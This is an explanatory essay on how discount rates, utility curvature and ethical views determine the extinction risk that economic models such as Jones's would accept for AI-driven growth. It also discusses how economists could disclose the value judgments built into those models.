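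Official figures also have a political advantage. OMB invited public comments on its 2023 draft and had outside experts review it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that oversees regulation, then published a detailed response to both. In the UK, Freeman and Groom surveyed a wide range of people and consulted academic experts before ministers decided which recommendations to accept. Voters can also remove a government whose choices they dislike, which they can't do to an economist who sets pure time preference to 1% in a working paper.

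Even with this procedure, people may overlook the ethical choices. A health economist quoted in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* says people outside economics often treat discounting as "a bit of a dry mathematical constant in a spreadsheet". But publishing the parts of a discount rate at least lets critics challenge each one.

The American reversal is a more serious difficulty. With log utility and 2% growth, the 2003 rates of 7% and 3% imply pure time preference of 5% and 1%. In the example where AI raises growth to 10%, the break-even risks are then 20% and 50%. The 2023 rate of 2% implies pure time preference of zero and a break-even risk of about 80%. A modeller who followed US guidance would therefore have raised the acceptable risk of extinction at the end of 2023 and lowered it again in early 2025. OMB could defend the first change by pointing to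 two decades of new data on bond yields, but the second restored figures based on older data because a new president preferred the old rule.

Americans elected a president who favoured less regulation, and the rules changed, which is arguably how political accountability should work. That is a good reason for a federal agency to follow the current circular when it regulates oil wells. It is a much weaker reason to use the same figures to decide whether to risk everyone's life, since about 96% of the people at risk live in other countries and later generations can't vote. HM Treasury claims less for its own rules, explaining in the introduction to *The Green Book* that the manual provides a framework for advice and "does not set these objectives or make policy decisions".

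Whether an official figure is appropriate therefore depends on the question. Shulman and Thornley ask whether governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes by the standards those governments apply to other dangers. The official value of a life is the right one for that question, even for a reader who thinks it is too low. Jones's spending calculation works in much the same way. But an economist who asks how much extinction risk society should accept can't settle how much future people matter by citing Circular A-4, because the economist would still have to explain why OMB's answer should be trusted.

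## Can moral disagreement be averaged into a single number?

An economist can ask many people for a discount rate or a value of γ and combine their answers, rather than picking a value alone or borrowing one from a government. The result depends heavily on what the economist averages.

### Averaging discount factors

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman asked economists with PhDs what real interest rate they would use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change. The 2,160 replies ranged from −3% to 27%, with an average close to 4%.

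Weitzman averaged the economists' discount factors rather than their discount rates. An economist's discount factor is the value they would give today to $1 at a later date. Suppose one economist recommends a discount rate of 1% and another recommends 5%. The table shows what $1,000 at different dates is worth today.

| Years from now | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Average value | Rate that gives the average value |
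|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $607 | $756 | 2.8% |
| 30 | $741 | $223 | $482 | 2.4% |
| 100 | $368 | $7 | $187 | 1.7% |
| 400 | $18 | Almost nothing | $9 | 1.2% |

Averaging the two rates would give 3% at every date, which makes $1,000 in 100 years worth only $50. The combined rate falls over time because the 5% economist soon gives the future almost no value, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% economist. For n economists with rates r₁ to rₙ, the combined rate over H years is

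R(H) = −(1/H) · ln[(e^(−r₁H) + … + e^(−rₙH))/n]

The survey replies closely fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high rates, and the method is named after it. The method produces a rate of 4.0% over one year, 3.3% over 30 years, 2.4% over 100 and 1.3% over 400. A loss of $1 million in 400 years is then worth about $6,300 today. At a constant 4%, it would be worth 11 cents.

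### Forecasts and values

Weitzman's method makes sense if there is one correct rate that nobody knows. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be correct, the expected present value of $1,000 received in 100 years is $187. But a survey respondent who answers 1% because they think future people matter as much as present ones is expressing a moral view, and there may be no correct rate to discover.

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that the economists could have read the question as asking for either a forecast or an ethical judgment. The words "interest rate" suggest market returns, while climate change brings ethics to mind. The survey also invited gut feelings.

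If the replies were forecasts, Weitzman's method lowers the long-run rate too much. The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one, so the spread of the replies exaggerates how uncertain the economist should be. With n independent and unbiased forecasters, an average forecast r̄ and a variance of σ² between forecasts, the combined rate is roughly

R(H) = r̄ − σ²H/(2n)

With Weitzman's data and 12 forecasters, the rate over 100 years is about 3.8%, and with 1,000 it is almost exactly 4%. Economists read the same papers and share assumptions, so 2,160 of them are much less informative than 2,160 independent forecasters. But even if their replies were only as informative as 12 independent forecasts, Freeman and Groom find that the rate over 400 years would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. The cost of emitting a tonne of carbon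 is about $16 if the replies are value judgments and Weitzman's method is the right way to combine them, but only $5 to $6 if they are forecasts.

If the replies were values, asking more people would measure the disagreement better without reducing it, and the economist would need a reason for choosing a particular way to combine them. A majority vote would choose the median rate, which doesn't fall over time. Freeman and Groom describe one possible justification for Weitzman's formula, in which the experts trade with each other. Impatient experts sell their claims on later consumption, so patient experts end up owning most of the distant future. With log utility, this trade leads to Weitzman's formula if wealth multiplied by ρ is the same for every expert. An expert with ρ = 0.1% would then need 20 times the wealth of one with ρ = 2%, which is hard to defend as giving them an equal say.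 Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, goes further and argues that no standard social preference generally supports the method.

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) offers a more intuitive defence. People with high discount rates have almost no interest in the distant future, so the method gives their opinions about it little weight and relies mostly on those of people who care about it. In the very long run, "a dictatorship of the patient takes hold". But someone who recommends 5% still has reason to care about the decision. They may believe that people alive now have better uses for the money, and they would have to help pay for the project.

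The method matters for AI too. In the earlier example with log utility, where AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%, a planner with ρ = 1% would accept a 50% risk of extinction and one with ρ = 5% would accept 20%. An economist could combine their views in at least four ways:

| What the economist averages | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| The two values of ρ | 29% |
| The two break-even risks | 35% |
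| Welfare, scaled so that both planners give a constant future the same total value | 40% |
| Welfare without scaling, as in Weitzman's method | 47% |

Without scaling, the patient planner has much more influence because lower discounting makes every future look more valuable.

### Groups that disagree about time

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, call the choice of discount rate an "ethical primitive". They argue that many opinions about it are legitimate and that economists shouldn't privilege any of them. They would instead use social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. *Discounting under Disagreement* shows that when a planner divides a shared resource efficiently among people with different time preferences, the group's rate eventually approaches the lowest rate of any member.

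A group with a falling discount rate can plan one thing and later do another. Suppose a committee gives equal weight to members with ρ = 1% and ρ = 5%. It can launch AI in 50 years for a benefit of 100, or wait another 20 years for a safer version worth 150. Today the committee values the earlier launch at 34 and the later one at 40, so it plans to wait. When year 50 arrives, a new committee with the same mix of views values an immediate launch at 100 and waiting at only 89, so it launches.

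In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) explain that the group can avoid this reversal by changing the weights over time. In the example, the committee in year 50 would have to give the patient view 88% of the weight. That might be fair if the original members had agreed to it, but Millner and Heal think such consistency is too much to demand from groups separated by decades or centuries.

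Voting can do better than averaging. Suppose three members with ρ of 1%, 2% and 6% meet every year to decide how much of a shared resource to consume. They have log utility, and the committee scales their welfare so that a constant future has the same total value for each. Because the committee can't bind its future decisions, it consumes like one person with ρ = 3%, the members' average. If the members vote instead, they consume like the median member, with ρ = 2%. Two of the three prefer this result. It is also better by the committee's own measure of welfare, under which the best constant ρ would be 1.8%.

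The group's rate may even have to be lower than any member's. Earlier work had shown that a planner who discounts at a constant rate and respects every unanimous preference of the people alive now must follow one person and ignore everyone else. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, avoid this by requiring the planner to respect a preference only when everyone in every generation shares it. People living in year 100 give their own welfare full weight, whereas people today discount it, so a planner who considers both will be more patient than people today. If the time horizon is long enough and people's utility functions differ, the planner must be more patient than the most patient individual, so in a society with rates of 1% and 5%, the planner's rate must be below 1%.

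This is a good argument for a low ρ if future people's preferences count now. Some economists reject that premise, including Marglin, who thought governments should reflect only the preferences of the living. Feng and Ke also assume that every generation will exist, which a decision about extinction puts in doubt. With log utility, a more patient planner accepts more risk from AI, so people who agreed on a low ρ might still disagree about how cautious to be.

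In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) models people who each keep their own view of how much the future matters but admit that they may change their mind, and who give weight to the views they might hold later. These people all agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, without an impartial planner to decide for them.

An earlier draft, *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, explains the mechanism with two camps. Each camp cares about next year's welfare as judged by a mixture of both camps. Next year's judgments depend on a mixture of the following year's, and so on, so the repeated mixing eventually removes the difference between the camps. Suppose the camps start with ρ of 1% and 5%, and each person has a 2.5% chance of switching every year, or about once in 40 years. Over 100 years, their discount rates on welfare would be 2.1% and 2.9%, and both would eventually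 approach 2.3%. In the AI example with log utility, the camps would accept risks of 34% and 31%, instead of 50% and 20%. In *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, Jaakkola and Millner find that the same chance of switching narrows the range of estimates of the cost of carbon by a factor of 4.6.

Millner's approach is attractive because nobody has to give up their current view. But people can change their minds for bad reasons. Someone who thinks ρ above zero is a bias might expect to become more impatient with age and see no reason to respect that future opinion.

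### Uncertainty about which moral theory is right

One person can also be unsure which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, examines how such a person should decide. One approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. For each option, the person multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by their confidence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total.

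Consider the earlier example of ten living people, with a 30% risk that AI kills everyone. Suppose someone's confidence is divided among three theories of population ethics:

| View | Confidence | Expected change in value from adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 40% | +66 |
| Critical-level | 35% | −14 |
| Average | 25% | −2 |

If this person follows the theory they find most plausible, they adopt AI. If they choose the option most likely to be right, they refuse, because they have 60% confidence in theories that oppose adoption. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, reject both rules and argue that a decision should reflect how much is at stake under each theory as well as how likely each theory is. By that standard, adopting AI has an expected value of +21.

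But the −2 for the average view is a change in average welfare, while the other figures are totals. Without AI, there will be 50 people, so one extra unit of welfare for a living person raises the total by 1 and the average by only 1/50. If the decision-maker multiplies the average view's figure by 50 to match the others, it becomes −99 and the expected value falls to −3, so they should refuse. The decision-maker could instead scale the theories so that each has the same variance across the options. With only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by confidence, and the result is 60% to 40% against AI.

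Large numbers of people can make the choice of scale even more important. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly favours the options preferred by the total and critical-level views, even when confidence in them is low. Suppose that, unless everyone dies, 40,000 people will be born later with a welfare of 6 each, whether or not society adopts AI. The gain on the person-affecting view is still 66, but on the total view a 30% risk of extinction causes an expected loss of about 72,000. Someone maximising expected moral value would therefore follow the total view even if they were 99% confident in the person-affecting view.

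This doesn't always favour caution. If AI would double the welfare of the 40,000 later people, the total view would support accepting the 30% risk. Greaves and Ord's result gives a reason to take future people seriously despite doubts about the total view. But someone could reasonably see the result as an objection to expected moral value if they find it absurd for a theory they consider 1% likely to settle every large decision.

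Bargaining does not require a common scale. The decision-maker imagines that each theory has a representative and looks for an agreement that improves on what would happen if the talks failed. One standard solution is to maximise the product of the representatives' gains, because the choice then doesn't depend on the units used for each theory. A person-affecting representative who wants AI soon and a total-view representative who wants it to be safe might agree on a short delay with a large safety budget. The result depends on the fallback if talks fail, and choosing that fallback can be as contentious as choosing a scale.

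### Split between two values of γ

In the simple model of when to switch the AI off, Jones assumes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A planner with γ = 1 runs the AI for 40 years, with a total risk of 33%, while one with γ = 2 stops after 4.5 years, with a risk of 4.4%. Someone who gives each value of γ a 50% chance of being right could reach any of these answers:

| Method | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
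|---|---|---|
| Average γ to 1.5 | 8.1 | 8% |
| Average the two recommended risks | 21 | 19% |
| Average the two recommended durations | 22 | 20% |
| Average utility, with today's consumption as the unit | 10 | 10% |
| Average utility, with consumption in dollars | 40 | 33% |
| Average utility, with consumption in millions of dollars | 4.7 | 4.6% |
| Bargain, with no AI if talks fail | 6.3 | 6% |
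| Bargain, with a coin toss between the two plans if talks fail | 19 | 18% |

The three rows for average utility describe the same people and the same technology. Changing the unit of consumption doesn't affect what either planner would do alone, because the economist resets ū so that a year of life is still worth six years of consumption. But it does change the size of one utility function relative to the other. With today's consumption of $40,000 as the unit, flow utility is 6 + log c at γ = 1 and 7 − 1/c at γ = 2. With dollars as the unit, the second function becomes 40,000 times smaller while the first stays the same, so log utility determines the result.

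Today's consumption is the most natural of the three choices, because both functions then agree on the value of a year of life today and on the value of an extra dollar today. But nothing in Jones's model requires them to match there. An economist could instead scale the functions so that each planner's favourite plan is an equally large improvement over having no AI, which would lower the acceptable risk to 5%. Millner and Heal warn that assuming different theories can be compared on one scale is "not innocuous".

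Averaging the recommended risks gives a much better result under γ = 1 than under γ = 2. At γ = 1, running the AI for 21 years provides about four-fifths of the largest possible gain. At γ = 2, it makes expected welfare 7% lower than if society had never used the AI. A planner who is sure that γ = 2 would prefer never using the AI to using it for more than about ten years.

### When a decision needs one number

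In Jones's richer model, the largest risk worth taking for 10% growth is 35% at a γ of 1.01 and 4.9% at a γ of 2. If a society is split evenly between these two values, the average of its members' limits is about 20%, the same as in a society where everyone's limit is 20%. If the actual risk is 15%, everyone in the second society would go ahead, but half of the first would consider the risk too high.

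The method of averaging doesn't matter when everyone would make the same choice. People with either value of γ would accept a 3% risk and refuse a 40% risk. They disagree about risks between 4.9% and 35%, but a society facing a single yes-or-no decision can count how many people would accept the risk without agreeing on a maximum. A majority vote can give a different result from an average. If one person would accept a risk of up to 35% and two would accept up to 4.9%, the average limit is 15%, which would allow a 10% risk that two of the three would refuse.

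A government needs a single number, or a schedule of numbers, when many officials have to apply the same rule. A regulator also needs one to write a maximum risk into law before anyone knows how dangerous a particular AI system will be. The median has a practical advantage over the average, because people can influence it much less by exaggerating their views. But using the median still lets a majority impose a risk of death on people who would have refused it.

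## Can facts and values be separated in these models, and how can the values be made visible?

A society that can't agree on one number could instead have economists report what is likely to happen and let the public decide how much each result matters. Lionel Robbins made the best-known case for this separation in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). "Economics deals with ascertainable facts; ethics with valuations and obligations," he wrote. He imagined a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on whether charging interest is moral, but all except perhaps Lenin might well agree on what happens when a state controls interest rates.

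Robbins accepted that economists could discuss ethics, just as botanists can have opinions about gardens. He denied only that economics could prove ethical conclusions, or ethics economic ones.

This standard would remove a lot from a model of AI catastrophe. Robbins argued that nobody can compare the satisfaction two people get from their incomes. If one person has £1,000 and another has £2,000, asking them cannot establish who gains more from an extra pound, and a blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Treating people as equally capable of satisfaction may be convenient in a democracy, but he considered it a convention, not a scientific result. A planner who adds up everyone's utility relies on that convention. Even if economists could measure the total, they would still have to show that society ought to maximise it.

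What survives is a menu. With the growth of 10% and yearly extinction risk of 1% that Jones assumes in the simple model, it would look like this:

| Years of AI | Consumption per person | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 times today's | 5% |
| 20 | 7.4 times today's | 18% |
| 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |

An economist who followed Robbins would stop here and let the public choose a row. But whoever made the table has already decided which columns the public needs, and left out inequality and whether people still control their own future.

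### Terms that describe and judge at once

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that many ordinary words both describe and evaluate. Calling a ruler cruel describes the ruler's conduct and condemns it. Someone who didn't understand what is bad about cruelty would struggle to say which new acts were cruel.

"Existential catastrophe" works the same way. Bostrom's definition, which Thorstad (2023) quotes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Estimating the probability of that loss requires some idea of what is desirable. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 20% chance of keeping people as rich dependants, and a 70% chance of leaving them in charge. One reports a 10% probability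 of existential catastrophe and the other reports 30%, because only the second counts rich dependence as a catastrophe. No further evidence about AI would resolve that disagreement.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by describing each outcome in plain words and giving it a separate probability. Thorstad similarly models only human extinction and leaves other existential catastrophes for separate treatment.

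The economist Partha Dasgupta observed in *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* (2005) that economists often talk as if they shared the same values and disagreed only about facts. He thought this was because economists had built the ethical foundations of their subject more than fifty years earlier and now regarded them as "a settled matter". He considered these foundations broad enough to include the main ethical theories as special cases. Putnam and the economist Vivian Walsh replied in *A Response to Dasgupta* (2007) that he had seriously misread Putnam's view of how facts, theories and values are entangled. If facts and values are entangled, economists can't settle the ethics once and then work only on facts, because each new measure involves new value judgments.

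Dasgupta himself later gave an example of a dispute about values that looked like one about facts. In *Discounting climate change* (2008), he traces the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus mainly to pure time preference. Newspaper reports on the *Stern Review*, and even the review itself, gave the impression that its case rested on new climate science. But the economist William Cline had reached similar conclusions in 1992, using nearly the same ethical parameters and much older science.

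The foundations are also less settled than economists may assume. In a footnote, Dasgupta calls prioritarianism ad hoc and wonders why it should have a name, though many philosophers defend it.

### Mixed claims and the cost of error

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim a "mixed claim" if at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. An example is "Halving the death rate would raise welfare by a third." Economists can test this claim once they define welfare, but the result depends on the definition, because longer lives may raise total welfare without raising the average.

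"Value of life" is another mixed term. Jones replaces the unobserved constant ū in the break-even formula with the value of a year of life, which "we observe". But economists observe only how much money people accept for taking small risks, and calling this the "value" of life hides the judgment that it measures what life is worth. Alexandrova would allow such claims, since a science of well-being without them would have little to say about well-being. But she wants researchers to state the value judgments openly, check whether people dispute them, and consult those affected.

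Even a purely factual input can involve a judgment about how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists need stronger evidence to accept that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In Jones's simple model, AI is worth using at a yearly extinction risk of 1% but not at 2%. A researcher whose evidence fits both figures has to decide how much proof to require before calling the AI safe enough, knowing that rejecting a safe AI would mean less growth and accepting a dangerous one could kill everyone.

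Economists make such judgments when they choose which way to err. Jones assumes growth of 10% to give AI's usefulness "the benefit of the doubt". Growiec and Prettner call their results conservative because the true risk may be higher than they assume. But Jones uses "conservative" for a planner who accepts little risk, so the word can mean either understating a danger or being careful about it.

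Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities instead. This works fairly well here, since a scientist can supply the odds without knowing the planner's values. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, for example, a planner with log utility who must fix the running time in advance would use the AI for about 7.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 11%. Rudner answered that settling on those odds also means accepting a hypothesis. He was right, but that leaves the scientist a much smaller judgment than choosing between 40 years of AI and none.

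Most inputs can therefore be split if economists describe them more carefully:

| Input | What economists can report | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | The odds and the evidence for them | How much evidence is enough to act on |
| Existential catastrophe | The odds of each outcome in plain words | Which outcomes are catastrophes |
| Value of life | What people pay for small cuts in risk | Whether that price should decide |
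| Curvature, γ | How people save, insure and vote on taxes | Whether society should weigh gains the same way |
| Pure time preference, ρ | How impatient people are | Whether later welfare matters less |
| Welfare | Consumption, health and years of life | What makes a life good, and how to add up lives |

The break-even risk can't be split in this way, because calculating it requires an answer to every question in the last column.

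### Are the values disguised?

The papers themselves mostly do not disguise their value judgments. The first finding in Jones's introduction is that curvature is "very important", and Jones explains twice that he sets the utility of being dead to zero. Bostrom mentions existing people in his title. Growiec and Prettner write out three rival social welfare functions. They also warn that a few political leaders or company heads, who seem unusually willing to gamble, may make the decision for everyone. They explain that their low-curvature results partly represent this possibility, so readers know whose preferences those results might describe.

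Some of their wording still makes moral choices look like facts. They write that "the true functional form" of utility is unknown, as if better data might reveal it. They also suggest that if society gives extinction more weight than its probability alone justifies, the extra weight simply adds to the discount rate, which their tables already vary. But at a curvature of 1.5, a higher discount rate can raise the risk their planner tolerates. A society that especially feared extinction should accept less risk, so varying the discount rate doesn't capture that fear.

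Abstracts disclose much less than the papers do. In its published 2024 abstract, *The AI Dilemma* asks under what conditions society should continue with AI. The abstract doesn't mention curvature, discounting or future people, though it also gives no number that could mislead anyone. Growiec and Prettner conclude in their abstract that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial spending on safety, without naming a level of curvature. This is a fair summary, because their planner would spend a lot at low curvature too. Their stronger result, that AI must be almost perfectly safe, depends on curvature, as they acknowledge in the introduction. It also depends on where they set the zero point of utility, which they don't say there. Their tables of tolerable risk vary curvature, growth and the discount rate, but always start from the same level of consumption relative to subsistence.

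Readers lose the most information about a model's value assumptions when writers replace the planner with real people. Dasgupta openly follows a convention of writing "society" for whoever is evaluating. Jones similarly describes how much risk society is "willing to bear". A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture by Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, keeps the planner and the condition "With a log utility". In its article a year later, SIEPR reported that "people would accept a substantial chance" of AI ending humanity within 40 years.

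The result comes from assuming log utility, but the sentence reads as if people had been surveyed. In the same article, Jones refers more carefully to "people with log preferences in the simple model". The article also reports Jones's warning that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. Readers who finish it can therefore work out that the result depends on log utility, but not if they remember only the one-in-three gamble.

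### Conditional sentences and tipping points

The easiest remedy is to state the value assumptions a recommendation depends on. Houlden does this in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by explaining that "it is optimal to" means optimal for a planner with a particular discount rate. But Houlden explains this only once, and then writes that "we should" leave the AI on until a certain point. The discount rate is also the wrong assumption to state for the first model in the post, where it cancels out and the curvature of the utility function matters a great deal.

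A better sentence would name every value that could change the answer. One of Jones's results could be stated this way, clumsily but briefly enough for an abstract: "A planner who adds up everyone's welfare, values extinction at zero, sets γ at 2 and discounts welfare at 1% a year net of births would accept a risk of at most 4.9% for growth of 10%."

Economists can also report the value at which the advice changes. With Jones's baseline settings, and no change in death rates, the formula for the largest risk worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10% simplifies to

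δ* = 4/[γ(30γ − 19)]

At γ = 2 this is 4/82, or 4.9%. A reader who already has an estimate of the risk can solve the equation for γ instead:

| Extinction risk | The planner refuses 10% growth if γ is above | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | Never refuses |
| 5% | 2.0 | Never refuses |
| 10% | 1.5 | Never refuses |
| 20% | 1.2 | Never refuses |
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.8 |

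If one person chooses γ = 2 and another chooses γ = 3, the second column shows that they agree about a 10% risk but disagree about a 3% risk. They don't need to average their values to see this. The last column shows that if AI halves the death rate, arguing about curvature won't settle a disagreement about a 20% risk, so people who disagree about it would do better to discuss longer lives and population.

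### Several ethical views side by side

An ordinary sensitivity table varies numbers such as γ and ρ but keeps the same moral theory. The next table changes only the ethical view. Throughout, AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate, γ is 2, and birth and death rates both start at 1%.

| Ethical view | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Total view, as in Jones's model | 29% |
| Average welfare at each date | 4.9% |
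| Only people alive today count | 22% |
| Total view, with a world after humanity worth half the future without AI | 45% |
| Total view, with everyone dying together twice as bad as separate deaths | 15% |

These results come from small changes to Jones's formula, so they take an economist little extra work. Readers who reject the total view no longer have to guess what the model would imply under their own view.

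A disclosure table can record the moral choices behind a single result. The one below covers the 4.9% cutoff that the working paper version of Jones's 2024 article reports for the case where γ is 2 and death rates don't change.

| Choice | Jones's setting | Reason in the paper | Cutoff under another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 2 (also 1.01 and 3) | Other economists use values above 1, and the results at 1 or below are unappealing | 35% at 1.01; 1.9% at 3 |
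| Pure time preference, net of births | 1% | None | 2.4% at −0.45% |
| Value of a year of life | Six years of consumption | The value of a statistical life in the US | 8.7% at three years |
| Adding up people | Total view | None | 4.9% on the average view, if births equal deaths |
| World without humans | Zero | Normalisation | 9.3% if worth half the future without AI |
| Everyone dying at once | Same as separate deaths | Each person's risk is the same | 2.4% if twice as bad |
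| Animals and digital minds | No term for them | None | Depends on their weight and welfare |

The column of reasons is probably the most useful. It separates the choices Jones defends from those economists make by habit, and the habitual ones have effects of similar size. A table like this would take half a page.

### Letting the public revise the question

Readers can learn from disclosure which values an economist used, but not which values a society should choose. The climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a model of policy advice for making that choice in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). Experts act as mapmakers, describing several routes and the side effects of each. Policymakers and the public respond, the experts revise the map, and people may revise their goals. Edenhofer and Kowarsch reject the idea that the public can set its goals first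 and then ask experts for the best means, because people often learn what a goal involves only when they see what they would have to give up to pursue it.

Robbins was more pessimistic. He wrote that when people disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or of living and letting live. But people do reconsider their ends when they see the consequences. Jones did when he saw that log utility would justify almost any gamble for infinite consumption. Someone who counts only people alive today might hesitate to accept a 97% risk of death, and someone who counts all future people might hesitate to delay AI for 170 years.

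A map for AI could compare immediate development, a ten-year delay and a permanent ban. For each, it could show the chance of extinction, the number of people likely to die of old age during a delay, the growth in incomes and who would end up in control. Citizens could then discuss these results without learning what γ means. Future people couldn't take part, and the organisers would still have a lot of influence because they would choose which policies to compare and whom to invite.

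### What disclosure can miss

A modeller who reports results for a range of values still chooses which values to include. Jones's table jumps from γ = 1.01 to γ = 2, so it leaves out the values closest to the best UK estimates. Growiec and Prettner say their range of curvature values "comfortably" includes the reasonable ones. They mention a discount rate of zero, which many philosophers would choose, only in their discussion, because it would make total welfare infinite.

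Being open about values also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. In August 2025, Houlden added a note saying that the code behind the post's table of optimal pauses had an error. The code had found pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but not always the best overall. Houlden published new code and left the old table in place. Readers who had already copied its figures may never see the correction.

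The structure of a model is harder to disclose than its parameters. Thorstad discusses a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe. In one version of their model, the programme costs between $0.125 and $5 for each extra year of human life. When Thorstad adds other dangers, bringing humanity's total risk of extinction to 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000.

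Thorstad uses the total view throughout, so none of this increase comes from a change in ethics. Varying the discount rate or curvature wouldn't have revealed it. Thorstad complains that in such debates many of the most important parameters are "neither modeled nor discussed".

Growiec and Prettner test one structural choice by modelling both an immediate one-time risk and a yearly risk that rises with consumption towards a maximum. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, their planner would accept a maximum yearly risk of 1.7% at a curvature of 1, but only 0.009% at 1.5. Modellers can test only the alternatives they think of.

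Structural choices can be moral as well as factual. Houlden extends Jones's simple model by letting the population grow at a rate n while the AI is running. The planner then stops using the AI when the value of a year of life reaches g/(δ − n), instead of g/δ. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the original planner never uses the AI. If the AI also makes the population grow by 0.5% a year, a planner with log utility uses it for almost seven years, because the extra people partly make up for the chance that everyone dies. If n is as large as δ, the planner never switches the AI off. Readers of a table that varied only g, δ and γ would not see that new people could compensate for the risk to existing ones.

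Dasgupta points out that the standard formula makes another moral assumption by leaving out any self that lives through time. It therefore treats one long life the same as two short ones. Many people think that how much to save for one's own old age and how much to leave to one's children are different moral questions. No value of ρ or γ can represent that difference, so an economist who wants to include it needs a different welfare function.
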